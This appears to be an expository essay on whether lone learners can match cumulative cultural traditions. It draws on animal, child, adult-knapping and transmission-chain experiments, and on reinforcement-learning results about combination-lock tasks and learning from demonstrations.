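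Demonstrators may have helped in a similar way. Some pushed the blue tab, went round and then pushed the red one, while others squeezed through the gap and moved both tabs in a single motion. All five bees that learned had followed demonstrators that squeezed through, often so closely that they squeezed through behind them, so they encountered the first push and the sugar almost together. None of the five bees paired with the two-push demonstrators learned. With only 15 bees, however, this could be chance. If the demonstrator's style made no difference, all five successes would still fall among the ten bees that followed squeezing demonstrators about one time in twelve.

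Bridges's team borrowed the idea from a puzzle that Alice Auersperg and her colleagues had given to Goffin's cockatoos. It had five interlocking locks, and only the last one released the food. In 2013 Auersperg's team reported that one bird had opened all five unaided in less than two hours. So some lone learners can get through a series of unrewarded steps, and how far they get depends on the learner as well as on the feedback.

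### Adults with a lump of glass

Researchers have run a version of this test on humans too. The oldest widespread stone tools, called Oldowan, are about 2.6 million years old. Their makers struck one stone with another to knock off sharp flakes, a technique called knapping. Several archaeologists had argued that knapping was already too difficult to learn without copying, because people in experiments improved more when someone taught them. But those experiments gave everybody some instruction, so they could only show that teaching helps.

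Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, put 28 German adults, one at a time, in a room with a painted glass hemisphere ten centimetres across, a river cobble, a block of granite and a box of money whose door was tied shut with a rope. They gave each person four hours to get the money using what was in the room, without teaching them to knap or mentioning cutting. In a questionnaire afterwards, 25 of the 28 said they had never seen anybody knap.

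All 25 participants struck stone or glass in ways that archaeologists recognise as knapping, and 22 made a sharp edge and used it as a cutting tool without further help. The first blow that could have broken something came after about 21 minutes on average, and the first that produced a usable edge after 36. Most people began by pounding the rope with the cobble, rubbing it or picking at its fibres, and they made about a dozen such attempts on average before trying anything that might produce a tool. Between them they discovered four techniques: hitting the glass with a cobble held in the other hand, striking it against the granite, setting it on a hard surface and hitting it from above, and throwing it. Two participants had never heard of stone tools, and each made a first cutting edge in under 25 minutes.

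By the logic of the latent-solution test, this result shows that humans can start knapping without copying anyone. The flakes had edge angles within the Oldowan range, but they broke off closer to the edge than ancient ones did, as beginners' flakes usually do. Some Oldowan toolmakers were experts, and Snyder and colleagues suspect that practice alone would bring a person to that level, but they did not test this.

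The task also made it easier to learn alone. About 69 per cent of the relevant blows broke something and left a usable edge, so people could see within a second whether a blow had worked. Anyone who used up a hemisphere could ask for another. Participants earned twelve euros an hour whether or not the door opened, and there was no penalty for mistakes. A sailor on King William Island had far stronger reasons to try, but if he ruined his autumn caribou skins, he could not ask for more.

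The participants also brought cultural knowledge to the experiment. None of them knew how to knap, but all of them had presumably used knives and scissors since childhood and knew that broken glass cuts. The experiment excluded knowledge of knapping but not the idea of a cutting edge, which an ancient toolmaker may have had to discover. Snyder and colleagues respond that orangutans in another experiment began striking stones against a fixed surface without having seen it done. The chimpanzees at Chimfunshi made no flakes, so the ape evidence is mixed.

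### Children with sticks, plasticine and hooks

Young children have absorbed less culture than adults, so psychologists have studied them to look for the limits of what people can invent unaided. In a 2016 study by Eva Reindl and her colleagues, *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*, children aged two to three and a half tried twelve problems modelled on what wild apes do with tools. In eleven of the twelve, some children used a tool spontaneously. They also did better on the tasks based on behaviours that are more common among wild apes. Small children and apes seem to find the same tasks easy, and on this evidence children have no advantage over apes when using tools without help.

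Children found building tasks much harder. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* (Reindl, Apperly and colleagues, 2017), children aged four to six had to make something as tall as possible from sticks and plasticine. Adults who attempt a similar task with spaghetti often do best with a tripod, three legs joined at the top, which they can keep building on. None of the 23 children who had no model to look at made a tripod, nor had any of 17 children in an earlier pilot. Another 23 children watched an adult build a tripod 46 centimetres high, and 27 saw only the finished tower.

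The children with a model built towers about 28 centimetres high on average, compared with 18 for those without. It made no difference whether they had watched the tower being built or only seen it finished. Children can evidently learn a good deal from a finished object alone, at least when its construction is plain to see. Yet only five of the fifty children made a full tripod or a taller version, and five others made smaller ones. One child with no model reached 41 centimetres by another method, and only ten of the children with a model built higher. The tripod is one of several ways to build a tall tower, just as explorers with rifles had more than one way to hunt seals.

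The forty failures show only what a small child will think of in one short session. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* (2018) acknowledges this limit by distinguishing between culture-dependent traits, which particular individuals can acquire only from others, and cumulative culture, which even adults could not invent alone. The tripod is culture-dependent for four-year-olds, but an adult who had grown up alone might still think of it.

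Older children do invent more. Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal (2026), in *It's not who you know*, gave 256 English schoolchildren aged 7 to 11 a set of tasks, including one in which they could make a hook to retrieve an object. Older children were more likely to solve it, and more likely to use a hook when they did. The number of friends a child had in class made no difference, though the researchers had expected less popular children to be more inventive. The improvement with age could come from a more mature mind or from more experience of hooks, since an eleven-year-old has had four more years than a seven-year-old to see coat hooks, crochet needles and fishing tackle. The test cannot separate these two causes.

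*Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* (Caldwell, 2018) advises researchers against using "no individual could invent it" as their criterion, because it excludes traditions that have only begun to accumulate and because experimental tasks must be simple enough to finish in the time available. Most experimenters instead study whether learners in a chain improve on those before them. The latent-solution test still cannot check the claim about a human lifetime. A proper test would require raising a child with no culture and giving it decades with the materials for a bow, which would be unethical. If the child failed, nobody could tell whether it had lacked know-how or had been damaged by growing up without company.

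## Chains of learners compared with single learners in the laboratory

Experimenters cannot keep a person away from culture for a lifetime, but they can easily start a small tradition in a laboratory and watch what happens to it. In a transmission chain, each participant learns from the previous one and passes the result on. In a replacement group, several people work side by side, and newcomers replace the longest-serving members one at a time.

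### Paper aeroplanes and spaghetti towers

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental models for testing hypotheses about cumulative cultural evolution*, asked people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Stirling, to build either a paper aeroplane that would fly as far as possible or a tower of spaghetti and modelling clay that would stand as tall as possible. They ran ten chains of ten people for each task, and each chain took less than half an hour. Someone new joined every two and a half minutes, watched the others for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. Finished aeroplanes and towers stayed on display, labelled with their distances or heights, so participants could study the work of people they had never met.

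On average, later members of the chains built better aeroplanes and taller towers, although results within any one chain rose and fell considerably. The same improvement appeared in both tasks, even though tower builders could see the height as they worked and aeroplane folders found out how their planes flew only at the end. Outsiders who compared photographs of the designs rated those from the same chain as more alike than those from different chains, and those from neighbouring positions as more alike than those from distant ones. In *Studying Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory* (2008), a review of their results, Caldwell and Millen conclude that participants improved inherited designs by modifying them.

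Everyone had the same amount of time, so people late in the chain must have learned more from their five minutes of watching than people near the start. Caldwell treats this as the core of cumulative culture, in which each generation gets a more valuable shortcut. But a chain of ten had ten attempts and fifty minutes of building, compared with one attempt and five minutes for its first member. A person who folds ten aeroplanes in a row will probably make the tenth better than the first, even without culture.

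Miton and Charbonneau (2018), in *Cumulative culture in the laboratory*, object that performance may improve only because people learn faster in a group, without anything having accumulated. They also point out that laboratory tasks are simple. If one person could have reached the same result alone, the experiment does not show a chain achieving something no individual could. Critics therefore want to compare each chain with a single learner who gets as much time as the whole chain.

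### One person with the whole chain's time

*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015) is one of the few studies to compare chains of learners with people working alone. Participants had five minutes to build a basket from thirteen everyday materials, including newspaper, string, drawing pins and drinking straws, and then used it to carry as much dry rice as they dared over five metres. Ten people worked alone and made six baskets each. Another 180 formed thirty chains of six. In ten of the chains, participants could only inspect earlier baskets and hear how much rice they had carried. In ten others they could watch the previous person building, and in the last ten the previous person stayed to give spoken advice.

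The lone builders improved about as much as the chains. All ten made a better last basket than first, as did 23 of the 30 chains. The difference between the conditions was not statistically significant, though with only ten sets of baskets in each condition the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Advice did make baskets stronger. Excluding the first basket in each set, 1 of 50 broke in the chains with teaching, compared with 15 of 50 among the lone builders. A teacher can warn a pupil about a weakness that shows only under load, whereas a lone builder has to find it by breaking a basket. That does little harm when the basket holds rice, but a similar failure in a kayak could kill someone.

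Teaching matters less when people can work out how to make an object by looking at it. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, asked people to tie knots of varying difficulty. An experienced partner helped with the most complex knots, but people did as well on simpler ones by looking at a finished knot. A castaway might likewise be able to copy a simple abandoned tool without being taught.

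Chains of homing pigeons did better than pigeons learning alone. Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, released birds 8.6 kilometres from their loft near Oxford. Each of the ten chains began with one pigeon flying home alone twelve times, then twelve times with a partner new to the route. Another newcomer then replaced the first bird, and so on for five generations and sixty flights. For comparison, ten birds flew the route sixty times alone, and ten pairs flew it sixty times without changing partners.

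The solo birds and the fixed pairs stopped improving after about thirteen flights, when each had settled on its own roundabout route home. The chains kept improving, and by the end their routes were 1.2 kilometres shorter than at the end of the first generation. Their final routes were about a kilometre shorter than the solo birds' and nearly 0.9 kilometres shorter than the fixed pairs'. Some birds got lost or separated from their partners, so the final comparison includes only eight chains, nine solo birds and six pairs.

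A solo pigeon made some 47 more flights after it had stopped improving, because it had a route that got it home and didn't look for a better one. New partners disturbed this habit. Sasaki and Biro suggest that the pairs pooled what they knew, and that the birds kept changes that shortened the flight and dropped those that lengthened it. Other researchers think the process may be simpler. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports similar gains in simulated birds without sophisticated communication or thought, and Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, also favour a simple mechanism. More trials help a lone learner only if it keeps varying what it does, as a person flying the same route could by deciding to try a new heading each day.

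### The totem-pole game

The largest comparison, by Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, involved 570 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The students played a computer game in which they tried to build a valuable totem pole. A player starts with six raw materials and puts up to four items at a time into a workshop, which produces either a new item or a red cross. The six materials allow 209 combinations, and after four discoveries there are 1,000. A totem pole needs logs, and even the plainest log takes at least eight earlier discoveries, because the player must first have the tools to make an axe. The game saves each discovery as a recipe, but someone who inherits the recipes still has to remake every tool before using it.

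Some students played in chains of four, for 25 minutes each. Others played alone for 25 minutes on each of four separate days, carrying their recipes over from one day to the next. Others played alone for 50 minutes without a break, and the rest played for 25 minutes in groups of two or four whose members could look at one another's recipes.

The chains improved from one generation to the next, as chains usually do. After 100 minutes of total playing time, however, the lone players who came back each day outscored the chains by about 285 points (95 per cent interval 147 to 423). Totem poles in the game are worth between 50 and 7,410 points. The lone players also outscored the groups of four. If the researchers had compared the chains only with people who played for a single session, they would have concluded that culture had outperformed individual learning.

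The main reason for the difference was the time people spent catching up. In the fourth session, a lone player needed 3.2 minutes to remake the inherited tools and had 87 per cent of the session left for new ideas. The fourth person in a chain had fewer tools to remake but needed 8.7 minutes, which left 65 per cent of the session. Chains also passed on only the recipes that worked, so newcomers could waste time on combinations that somebody had already tried. A lone player could remember at least some of the failures.

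In chains, the time players took to catch up with their predecessors rose by about 1.6 minutes per generation. If it kept rising at that rate, a player about ten generations further down the chain would spend the whole session remaking old tools and discover nothing. Derex and colleagues mention theoretical models in which cumulative culture stalls in this way. Real societies lengthen childhood, specialise and write things down, which the game did not allow.

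Lone players who played for 50 minutes without a break slowed down, trying about 210 combinations in the first half and 176 in the second, and they finished no better than a chain of two. The students who came back on separate days kept up their pace. Six of the 59 dropped out and the researchers left them out of the analysis, which may have removed some of the least enthusiastic players.

### Whether the comparison is fair

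Derex and colleagues do not think a lone learner given the whole chain's time is the right standard. By the last session, the lone learner has had four times as much practice as anybody in the chain. In a longer experiment, boredom would distort the result in the other direction. Derex and colleagues also argue that one person cannot live as long as all the members of a tradition put together, and that culture is what lets people get round limits such as a short life.

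Their description of real life is right, but it also implies that a lone learner can do a good deal. If one person with the chain's total time does at least as well as the chain, then in this game the chain's advantage over a single player comes from having more time and more attempts, rather than from something only several minds can do. That fits the view that stranded explorers fail because they have too few trials, and it suggests that a learner with enormous numbers of trials might do very well without a culture.

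The game doesn't settle the matter, because it is small enough for one person to keep most of it in mind. A player who spends 100 minutes making totem poles doesn't also have to master sewing, sealing, snow houses and dog sledges. At some point a body of know-how becomes too large for one person to remember, however long they live. The lone players also had a perfect written record of their discoveries, which a castaway without paper would not have, and they could make hundreds of attempts without penalty and see each result immediately.

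### Larger and looser groups

Other experiments give each person the same time and vary the number of people. In 2013 Derex and three colleagues put players into groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The players saw how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a complicated virtual fishing net, and then had to make them. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved the designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills going. Henrich's population model predicts a similar pattern. However, we can learn little from this experiment about what one person could do with a great deal of time. A fair test of that would have been gruelling, because a lone participant would have had to play for 640 minutes to match the total time, as Derex and colleagues note in their 2024 paper.

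Adding people also wastes some of their effort. In the totem-pole game, 45 per cent of the combinations tried by members of pairs were new to the pair, while in groups of four only 34 per cent were new to the group. Players in the larger groups also spent more of their time checking what the others had done. A lone player has nobody to watch and, with a good memory, rarely repeats an attempt. For the same total hours of work, four people therefore get less searching done than one person, though they finish in a quarter of the time.

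Learners can also have too much contact with one another. In 2016 Derex and Boyd gave groups of players a game in which they mixed ingredients to make a remedy. The best remedies combined discoveries from separate lines of development. Players who could see everyone's results tended to copy the best remedy so far and abandon the other lines. Groups divided into smaller teams, with occasional contact between teams, kept more variety and reached complex remedies that the fully connected groups never made. Derex and Brand, in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, call the finding perhaps counter-intuitive, since one might expect more contact to mean more learning.

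A lone learner, like a group whose members all copy the best result, can become trapped in one line of development, as the solo pigeons did. A clever person who suspects this can set a promising design aside, spend a month on a worse one and come back. But that takes discipline and time, and a hungry person has little reason to work on the worse of two tools. In a population, different villages will have different habits anyway, so nobody has to make that sacrifice deliberately.

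### Whether the learners have to understand

A lone learner can also reason, which helps more if people improve their tools mainly by understanding them than if they mainly keep whatever happens to work.

Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi studied chains of learners in 2019 using a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and participants moved the weights in or out to make it go faster. It speeds up more easily when the weights are near the hub, because it then takes less energy to spin, and it gets an early push when they are suitably unbalanced at the start. Each participant had five trials, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. The researchers tested understanding separately by showing people pairs of wheels and asking which would be faster.

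The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding did not improve. In some chains people also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this did not help overall. People who inherited a theory about one of the two factors tended to concentrate on that factor and neglect the other.

On this evidence, a tradition can improve a device its members don't understand, as Boyd, Richerson and Henrich had claimed for bows. But the experiment had no lone participants with 25 trials, so it cannot show that the chain was necessary. Because every trial produced an exact speed, a patient person could have moved one weight at a time and kept each change that made the wheel faster, without any theory. Chains may also do relatively better at this task than in the totem-pole game, because a fast arrangement of four weights is as easy to copy as a slow one, so newcomers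 don't need more and more time to catch up.

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue the opposite in *The elephant in the room* (2020). In their view, improvements in technology are driven by technical reasoning, the ability to think about the physical properties of objects and what will happen when one acts on another. People use it to invent things and also to learn from others, because a learner has to make sense of a tool to reproduce it. In this account, other people's tools mainly give ideas to learners who can already reason about them.

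Miu, Boyd, Richerson and colleagues replied in *A theory limited in scope and evidence* (2020). They had hoped for a shift of attention from transmission to innovation, but thought that the theory lacked explanatory power and data. Osiurak and his colleagues supplied some data in 2021 with a partial replication of the wheel experiment, in which people's understanding of the wheel increased along the chains as its speed improved. The two experiments gave different results on whether understanding grows, and the later one does not show that better understanding caused the improvement, since people who inherit a faster wheel may learn from it why it is fast.

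The basket experiment offers some support for technical reasoning. Zwirner and Thornton credit their lone builders' success to an ability to foresee how a design would behave. People who had information about the previous basket changed more of its materials when it had carried little rice, so they were not copying blindly. In an early version of the totem-pole game, published in 2015, Derex and Boyd compared human players with simple learning programs and found that human reasoning was critical to making discoveries. They also found that groups made more complex totem poles than any lone player could in a single session of the same length. Reasoning evidently makes each trial more useful, but groups still benefit from making more trials.

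These are all games or brief tasks that were new to the students. The Hadza, a people of northern Tanzania, depend on bows for hunting, and Hadza men make and use them all their lives. In a 2021 study, Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza men how features of a bow affect the way it shoots, and compared their answers with what engineers know about bows. The men understood the effects of some features but not others.

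That result counts against both the view that people must understand a technology fully to make it well and the view that understanding plays no part. It cannot show what the people who first developed the bow knew, or that each man worked out his knowledge by himself, since he could have learned explanations from older bowyers along with the technique. A lone bowyer with the same understanding could improve the features he understood by thinking about them, but would have to find good settings for the rest by making one bow after another and keeping the designs that shot well.

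## How many trials a many-step skill takes to find

A bowyer who makes one bow after another learns something from each, because a slightly better bow shoots slightly farther. With other skills, a person may do nine steps correctly, get the tenth wrong and see no improvement.

A root might be edible only after ten preparation steps, each of which can be done in five ways, such as five lengths of soaking or five ways of grating. If only one combination works and all the others leave the root equally useless, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations to search. Someone who never repeats a failure will need about 4.9 million tries on average. At one try a day, that takes about 13,400 years. A computer that could simulate a million tries a second would need about five seconds.

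Now suppose the learner can tell when each step is right. The right soaking might remove a smell, and the right grating might make the pulp hold together, so the learner can settle each step before moving on to the next. Finding the right option among five takes three tries on average, so ten steps take about thirty tries, or a month at one a day.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who studied human problem solving, made the same comparison with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar guessing at random would try about fifty billion billion combinations on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs only about five hundred trials. Simon thought that a partial result helps in the same way as a click if a person can recognise it as progress. He also warned that the safe may exaggerate the saving, because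 it treats every arrangement as equally likely.

### What speed buys

A learner that makes a million tries a second makes 86.4 billion times as many as one that makes one try a day. But every extra step multiplies the number of combinations by five, so the faster learner can find recipes only about 15.6 steps longer in the same time (15.6 is the logarithm of 86.4 billion to base 5). In the time that the slow learner needs for a ten-step recipe, the fast one can find a recipe of 25 or 26 steps.

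| Steps in the recipe | No signal, one try a day | No signal, a million tries a second | A signal at each step, one try a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,400 years | 5 seconds | 1 month |
| 20 | 130 billion years | 18 months | 2 months |
| 30 | 1.3 billion billion years | 15 million years | 3 months |

A person trying one recipe a day without signals would need 21 years on average to find a six-step recipe and 107 years to find a seven-step one, so a lifetime is enough for about six steps. The fast computer could find a 22-step recipe in 38 years, and a thousand of them working together would add only four more steps. A person who gets a signal at each step would find a thirty-step recipe almost 15 million years sooner than the computer that gets none.

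### Locks that no method can pick

Researchers who study reinforcement learning call a task like the root recipe a combination lock. In the version in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), the program is always in either a good state or a bad one, but it cannot see which. Until the last step, everything looks the same and the reward is zero. At the end, the program gets a reward of 1 if it is in the good state and 0 otherwise. From each attempt, it therefore learns only whether one particular sequence of actions was right. The paper proves that the number of attempts needed grows as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of choices, just as in the recipe. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) builds its harder examples on a similar lock.

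Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) proved in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* that, with *K* actions and *H* steps, there are tasks in which any learning method needs on the order of *K*^*H* trials. The number also grows with the inverse square of how far the learner is allowed to fall short of the best possible result. Halving that margin takes four times as many trials, because a small advantage is hard to tell from luck.

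These proofs bear on the suggestion that lone learners fail because their minds are too weak. On a true combination lock, a genius does no better than anyone else who keeps a list of failures, because each failed attempt rules out only one combination. The genius has an advantage only if they already know something about the combination. But these are worst-case results, which show that such tasks exist without showing that sealing or bow-making is one of them.

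A lock can also have a very simple mechanism, which someone who already knows it can explain in a minute. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) points out that a lock can be described with only about as many hidden states as it has steps, whereas a description without hidden states typically needs a separate state for every sequence of actions. For the root, that means roughly ten states compared with nearly ten million.

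A learner needs far fewer tries if it can tell the stages of the work apart, even if it gets no reward for reaching them. Suppose a wrong step turns the pulp grey, and it stays grey whatever the cook does next. She doesn't know whether grey is good or bad, so at each stage she remembers one way of making grey pulp and one way of making white, then tries all five options for the next step on both. That takes at most ten tries a step, and fewer than a hundred in all, before she eats the results and learns which colour is right.

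Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that an approach along these lines works in general, if the program's current observation is enough to predict how well each action will turn out and actions have fixed results. Their upper limit on the number of trials needed grows with the sixth power of the number of steps, so doubling the steps multiplies it by about 64, whereas doubling the length of a lock squares the number of combinations. But the program has to explore systematically. Many popular programs mostly do what has worked best so far and occasionally act at random, and they are exponentially less efficient on such tasks.

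*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) describes a program called HOMER that explores in this systematic way. HOMER groups together observations that come from the same earlier situations and lead to the same later ones. It then trains itself to reach each group reliably, and explores one step further from there. The test task had rare and misleading rewards, and random search had a 10^−100 chance of reaching the best one, roughly the chance of guessing a 143-step version of the root recipe. HOMER consistently found a near-optimal solution, and standard programs did worse. A learner in a lock is therefore missing information about where it is, and that information need not come as a reward.

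HOMER relies on the assumption that its possible ways of sorting what it sees include a good one. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops that assumption and studies locks in which the program almost never sees the same thing twice. The program cannot tell which hidden state it is in or when it has left the right path, and starting it from a well-chosen range of situations does not solve the problem. A newcomer to the Arctic may be in a similar position with sea ice, because every patch looks a little different and he does not know which differences matter.

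### What changes the sum

The recipe has a single correct answer, but most practical problems have several. If *m* of the *N* combinations work, a learner who never repeats a failure needs (*N* + 1)/(*m* + 1) tries on average. If two of the five options work at every step, then 1,024 recipes work, and the search takes about 9,500 tries, or 26 years at one a day. The thirty-step search that took the fast learner 15 million years would then take ten days. This arithmetic supports the objection that a castaway needs only to kill seals and eat them, not to reproduce the Inuit method. The number of workable recipes can matter more than their length, but nobody has counted the ways to survive a winter on King William Island.

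Reasoning shortens the search by ruling out options before anyone tries them. Simon identified feedback from earlier attempts and experience of similar problems as the two things that make search selective. Someone who has prepared other bitter roots may see that three of the five options at each step won't work, which leaves 1,024 combinations and about 17 months of trying. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby argued that inborn abilities narrow the search in this way, so that improvisers don't face too many combinations. A long recipe can still leave too many to try, since two options at each of thirty steps make about a billion combinations. The reasoning must also be right, because someone who rules out the one soaking time that works will never find the recipe.

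A delayed signal makes each try take longer but doesn't change the number of tries. If each step of the ten-step recipe gives a clear signal that takes three weeks to appear, as the harm from nardoo probably did, thirty tries take 630 days. The delay also makes the signal harder to interpret, as it was for Wills.

Misleading feedback can be worse than delayed feedback. If the wrong option at one step makes the root taste better and the right one makes it taste worse, a cook who goes by taste will settle all ten steps in a month, but her recipe will fail. If she suspects that taste misled her at exactly one step, she has forty recipes to check, each differing from hers in one step, and will need about twenty more tries. If it misled her at two steps, there are 720 to check. But she may not suspect anything, particularly if the recipe partly works.

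Some tries can kill a human learner, a risk that a program in a simulator doesn't face. Suppose each try carries a 1 per cent risk of death. A lone learner who gets a signal at every step has about a 74 per cent chance of finding the ten-step recipe and surviving. Without signals, she will make about a hundred tries before one kills her, and her chance of finding the recipe is about one in 100,000. If the risk is 10 per cent, even the learner who gets signals succeeds only about 5 per cent of the time.

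### What the ratchet adds

A group whose members pass on what they learn can survive risks that a lone learner cannot. If one person dies at step six, the next can start there, provided that somebody was watching and knows how to do the first five steps. With the same 10 per cent risk of death per try and a signal at each step, the group needs the same thirty tries, which will kill about three people, but it almost certainly finds the recipe. A lone learner has one chance in twenty, because what he has learned is lost if he dies.

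Simon explained the value of keeping partial work with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have a thousand parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, they have to put down their work, and anything unfinished falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so an interruption destroys all his work on it. Hora makes stable units of ten parts and combines those into larger units, so he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon calculated that if there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption with each part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. According to a reading guide from MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch found an error in the calculation, but it changes the answer by only a factor of two, and the standard formula does give a ratio close to 2,000. If we think of the interruptions as deaths, Hora's method is like a tradition that keeps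 every finished part, while under Tempus's method each new person has to start from nothing.

*The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, gives a geometrical reason why bows improve by small changes. A large change helps only if it falls within a narrow cone of directions toward the distant best design, so improving an inherited bow that is already fairly good is far easier than designing one from scratch.

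A group can also divide the tries among its members. A thousand people who each tested a different recipe every day and reported their failures would find the ten-step recipe without any signals in about 13 years. But as with computers, the number of steps a group can manage grows only with the logarithm of its size, so a thousand people add only 4.3 steps, which is no real help with a thirty-step lock.

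Groups have a larger advantage when signals are slow. Suppose each step gives a signal, but only after twenty years, as with a food whose harm builds up gradually. A lone learner would need 600 years for thirty tries. If five families in a village each prepare the root differently, and everyone later copies the healthiest family, the village settles one step every twenty years and has the whole recipe in 200 years. Nobody has to understand why the recipe works, as with the Fijian taboos on toxic fish. But real families differ in many ways at once, so a village may need many more than five of them to tell which practice kept a family healthy.

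### When the ratchet slips

The cultural ratchet can only keep improvements that people notice. If a skill works like a combination lock, a person who has found nine of the ten steps still has an inedible root, like everyone else, so nobody has a reason to copy her. The group can at most remember which complete recipes have failed, and traditions don't do that very well. If people forget their failures and choose at random, the average search doubles to 9.8 million tries. Villages as well as individuals should therefore fail to find inventions that need many parts to be right at once, unless an incomplete version is useful.

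Incomplete versions of a technique often work poorly. Medieval ships in the Mediterranean steered with long oar-like rudders mounted on their sides, and by the late thirteenth century one of these measured 18 metres and weighed 11 tonnes. Shipbuilders then adopted the Baltic rudder, which hung on hinges at the stern. According to Boyd and colleagues, the first Mediterranean ships with one were hard to handle, because the rudder sat in the turbulent water behind the hull and turned the ship less strongly. Over the next several centuries builders added masts so that sails could help with steering, straightened the sternpost and streamlined the stern. A designer who tried the new rudder once and judged it by how the ship turned might well have given up. It presumably spread because it avoided the size and tackle of the old rudders, and so it stayed in use long enough for people to improve the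 ship around it.

Copying errors can also undo gains. If learners get each step right 95 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of them will get a ten-step recipe right, but only 21 per cent will get a thirty-step one right. In a village of fifty learners, ten or eleven would still know the thirty-step recipe. The next generation can copy them if it can tell who they are, which is easy with a bow but hard with a slow poison. Boyd and colleagues add that a good bowyer may go uncopied for reasons unrelated to his bows, such as being a poor shot, being unsociable or dying unexpectedly. Small groups have fewer experts, so they can lose a skill more easily, as in Henrich's model of Tasmania.

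The effort of learning what a group already knows may eventually stop the cultural ratchet. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, first altered Henrich's model so that the loss in copying grows in proportion to the level of skill. In Henrich's version, a population above the critical size improves indefinitely, but in Mesoudi's, average skill stops rising at *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)/*α*, where *N* is the number of learners, *β* is the spread of their results and *α* now sets how fast the copying loss grows with skill. Because this limit depends on the logarithm of *N*, doubling the population raises it by only a fixed amount.

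Mesoudi's more detailed model simulates individual people, each with 1,000 units of effort to use in a lifetime. Copying one step of a skill takes 5 units, and trying to invent the next step takes 10, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Each step builds on the one before it, and about half of the possible inventions at any step are useless, so inventing a new step takes about 20 units on average. The first generation has nobody to copy and invents about fifty steps. The second uses 250 units to copy those and can invent another 37 or so with the rest. Each generation adds fewer steps than the last, until people use almost all their effort copying just under 200 steps.

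In this model, culture takes people about four times as far as a lifetime of individual learning, because copying a step takes less effort than inventing one. Someone working alone could reach the same number of steps with four lifetimes of effort. But each step in the model is fairly easy to find, because half of the options work. If each step were like a lock that only one combination opens, inventing it would take far more effort than copying it, and the lone learner would fall much further behind.

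In Mesoudi's model, a larger population finds better versions of each step but does not add steps. The benefit of more people levels off at around a hundred if they copy the best version of each step from anyone, and at around a thousand if they copy everything from the most successful person. Copying everything from one person gives a worse result because it includes that person's bad choices, which nobody can replace once later steps depend on them.

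Mesoudi also let inventing and copying take less effort as knowledge accumulated, as they might with better instruments or printed books. Knowledge then grew faster for a time but still reached a limit, because he assumed that learning always takes some effort.

There is some evidence that people are taking longer to learn existing knowledge. Mesoudi reports B. F. Jones's analysis of 294 Nobel prize winners and notable inventors. The age at which they were most likely to make their great contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, largely because they trained for longer. Mesoudi admits that his model follows a single line of inventions, whereas real traditions have many lines that people can combine. The model also assumes that everyone must learn all existing knowledge, whereas real people specialise.

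### Starting from someone else's success

A learner who sees a complete and accurate demonstration can copy the ten steps and eat the root that evening, without any search. Even a partial demonstration shortens the search: somebody who remembers five of the ten steps has 3,125 combinations left to try, which will take about four years instead of 13,400. Somebody who remembers seven will need about two months.

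Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, found a way for a program to use a demonstration without imitating it. They explain it with a toy task called the blind cliff walk, in which a program walks along a cliff with *N* positions and gets a reward only at the far end. At each position, one action moves it forward and the other makes it fall off. A program that starts at the beginning and chooses at random needs on the order of 2^*N* steps to reach the reward. Salimans and Chen instead start the program one step from the end, at a position taken from a successful walk. It has only one choice to get right, and learns it almost immediately. They then move the start back one position at a time, so that the program always has one new choice to learn before a stretch it already knows. With this method, the learning time grows only with the square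 of *N*, which their tests confirmed.

For the root, the method would need someone to supply pulp already prepared through step nine. The learner tries the five options for step ten, then gets pulp prepared through step eight, and so on back to the raw root. This takes about thirty tries in total, the same as with a signal at each step. Because the demonstrator has done the earlier steps, the learner is always one unknown step from the reward, so the reward serves as the signal. A teacher can do something similar by giving an apprentice an almost finished parka to complete, then one at an earlier stage.

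Salimans and Chen tried the method on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one demonstration of about 15 minutes, using software that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The program eventually scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration, and used a reappearing key that the researchers had not known about. This took about 50 billion frames of play, or at least 26 years at the console's normal speed. The demonstration removed the need for an exponential search, but the program still needed a huge amount of practice on each short stretch of the game.

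The skill it learned was also fragile. When the researchers made the game repeat the program's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The method worked much worse on some other Atari games, including Gravitar and Pitfall. It also requires returning to any chosen moment and trying again from there, which is easy in a game the computer can save but impossible for a hunter who has frightened a seal away from its breathing hole.

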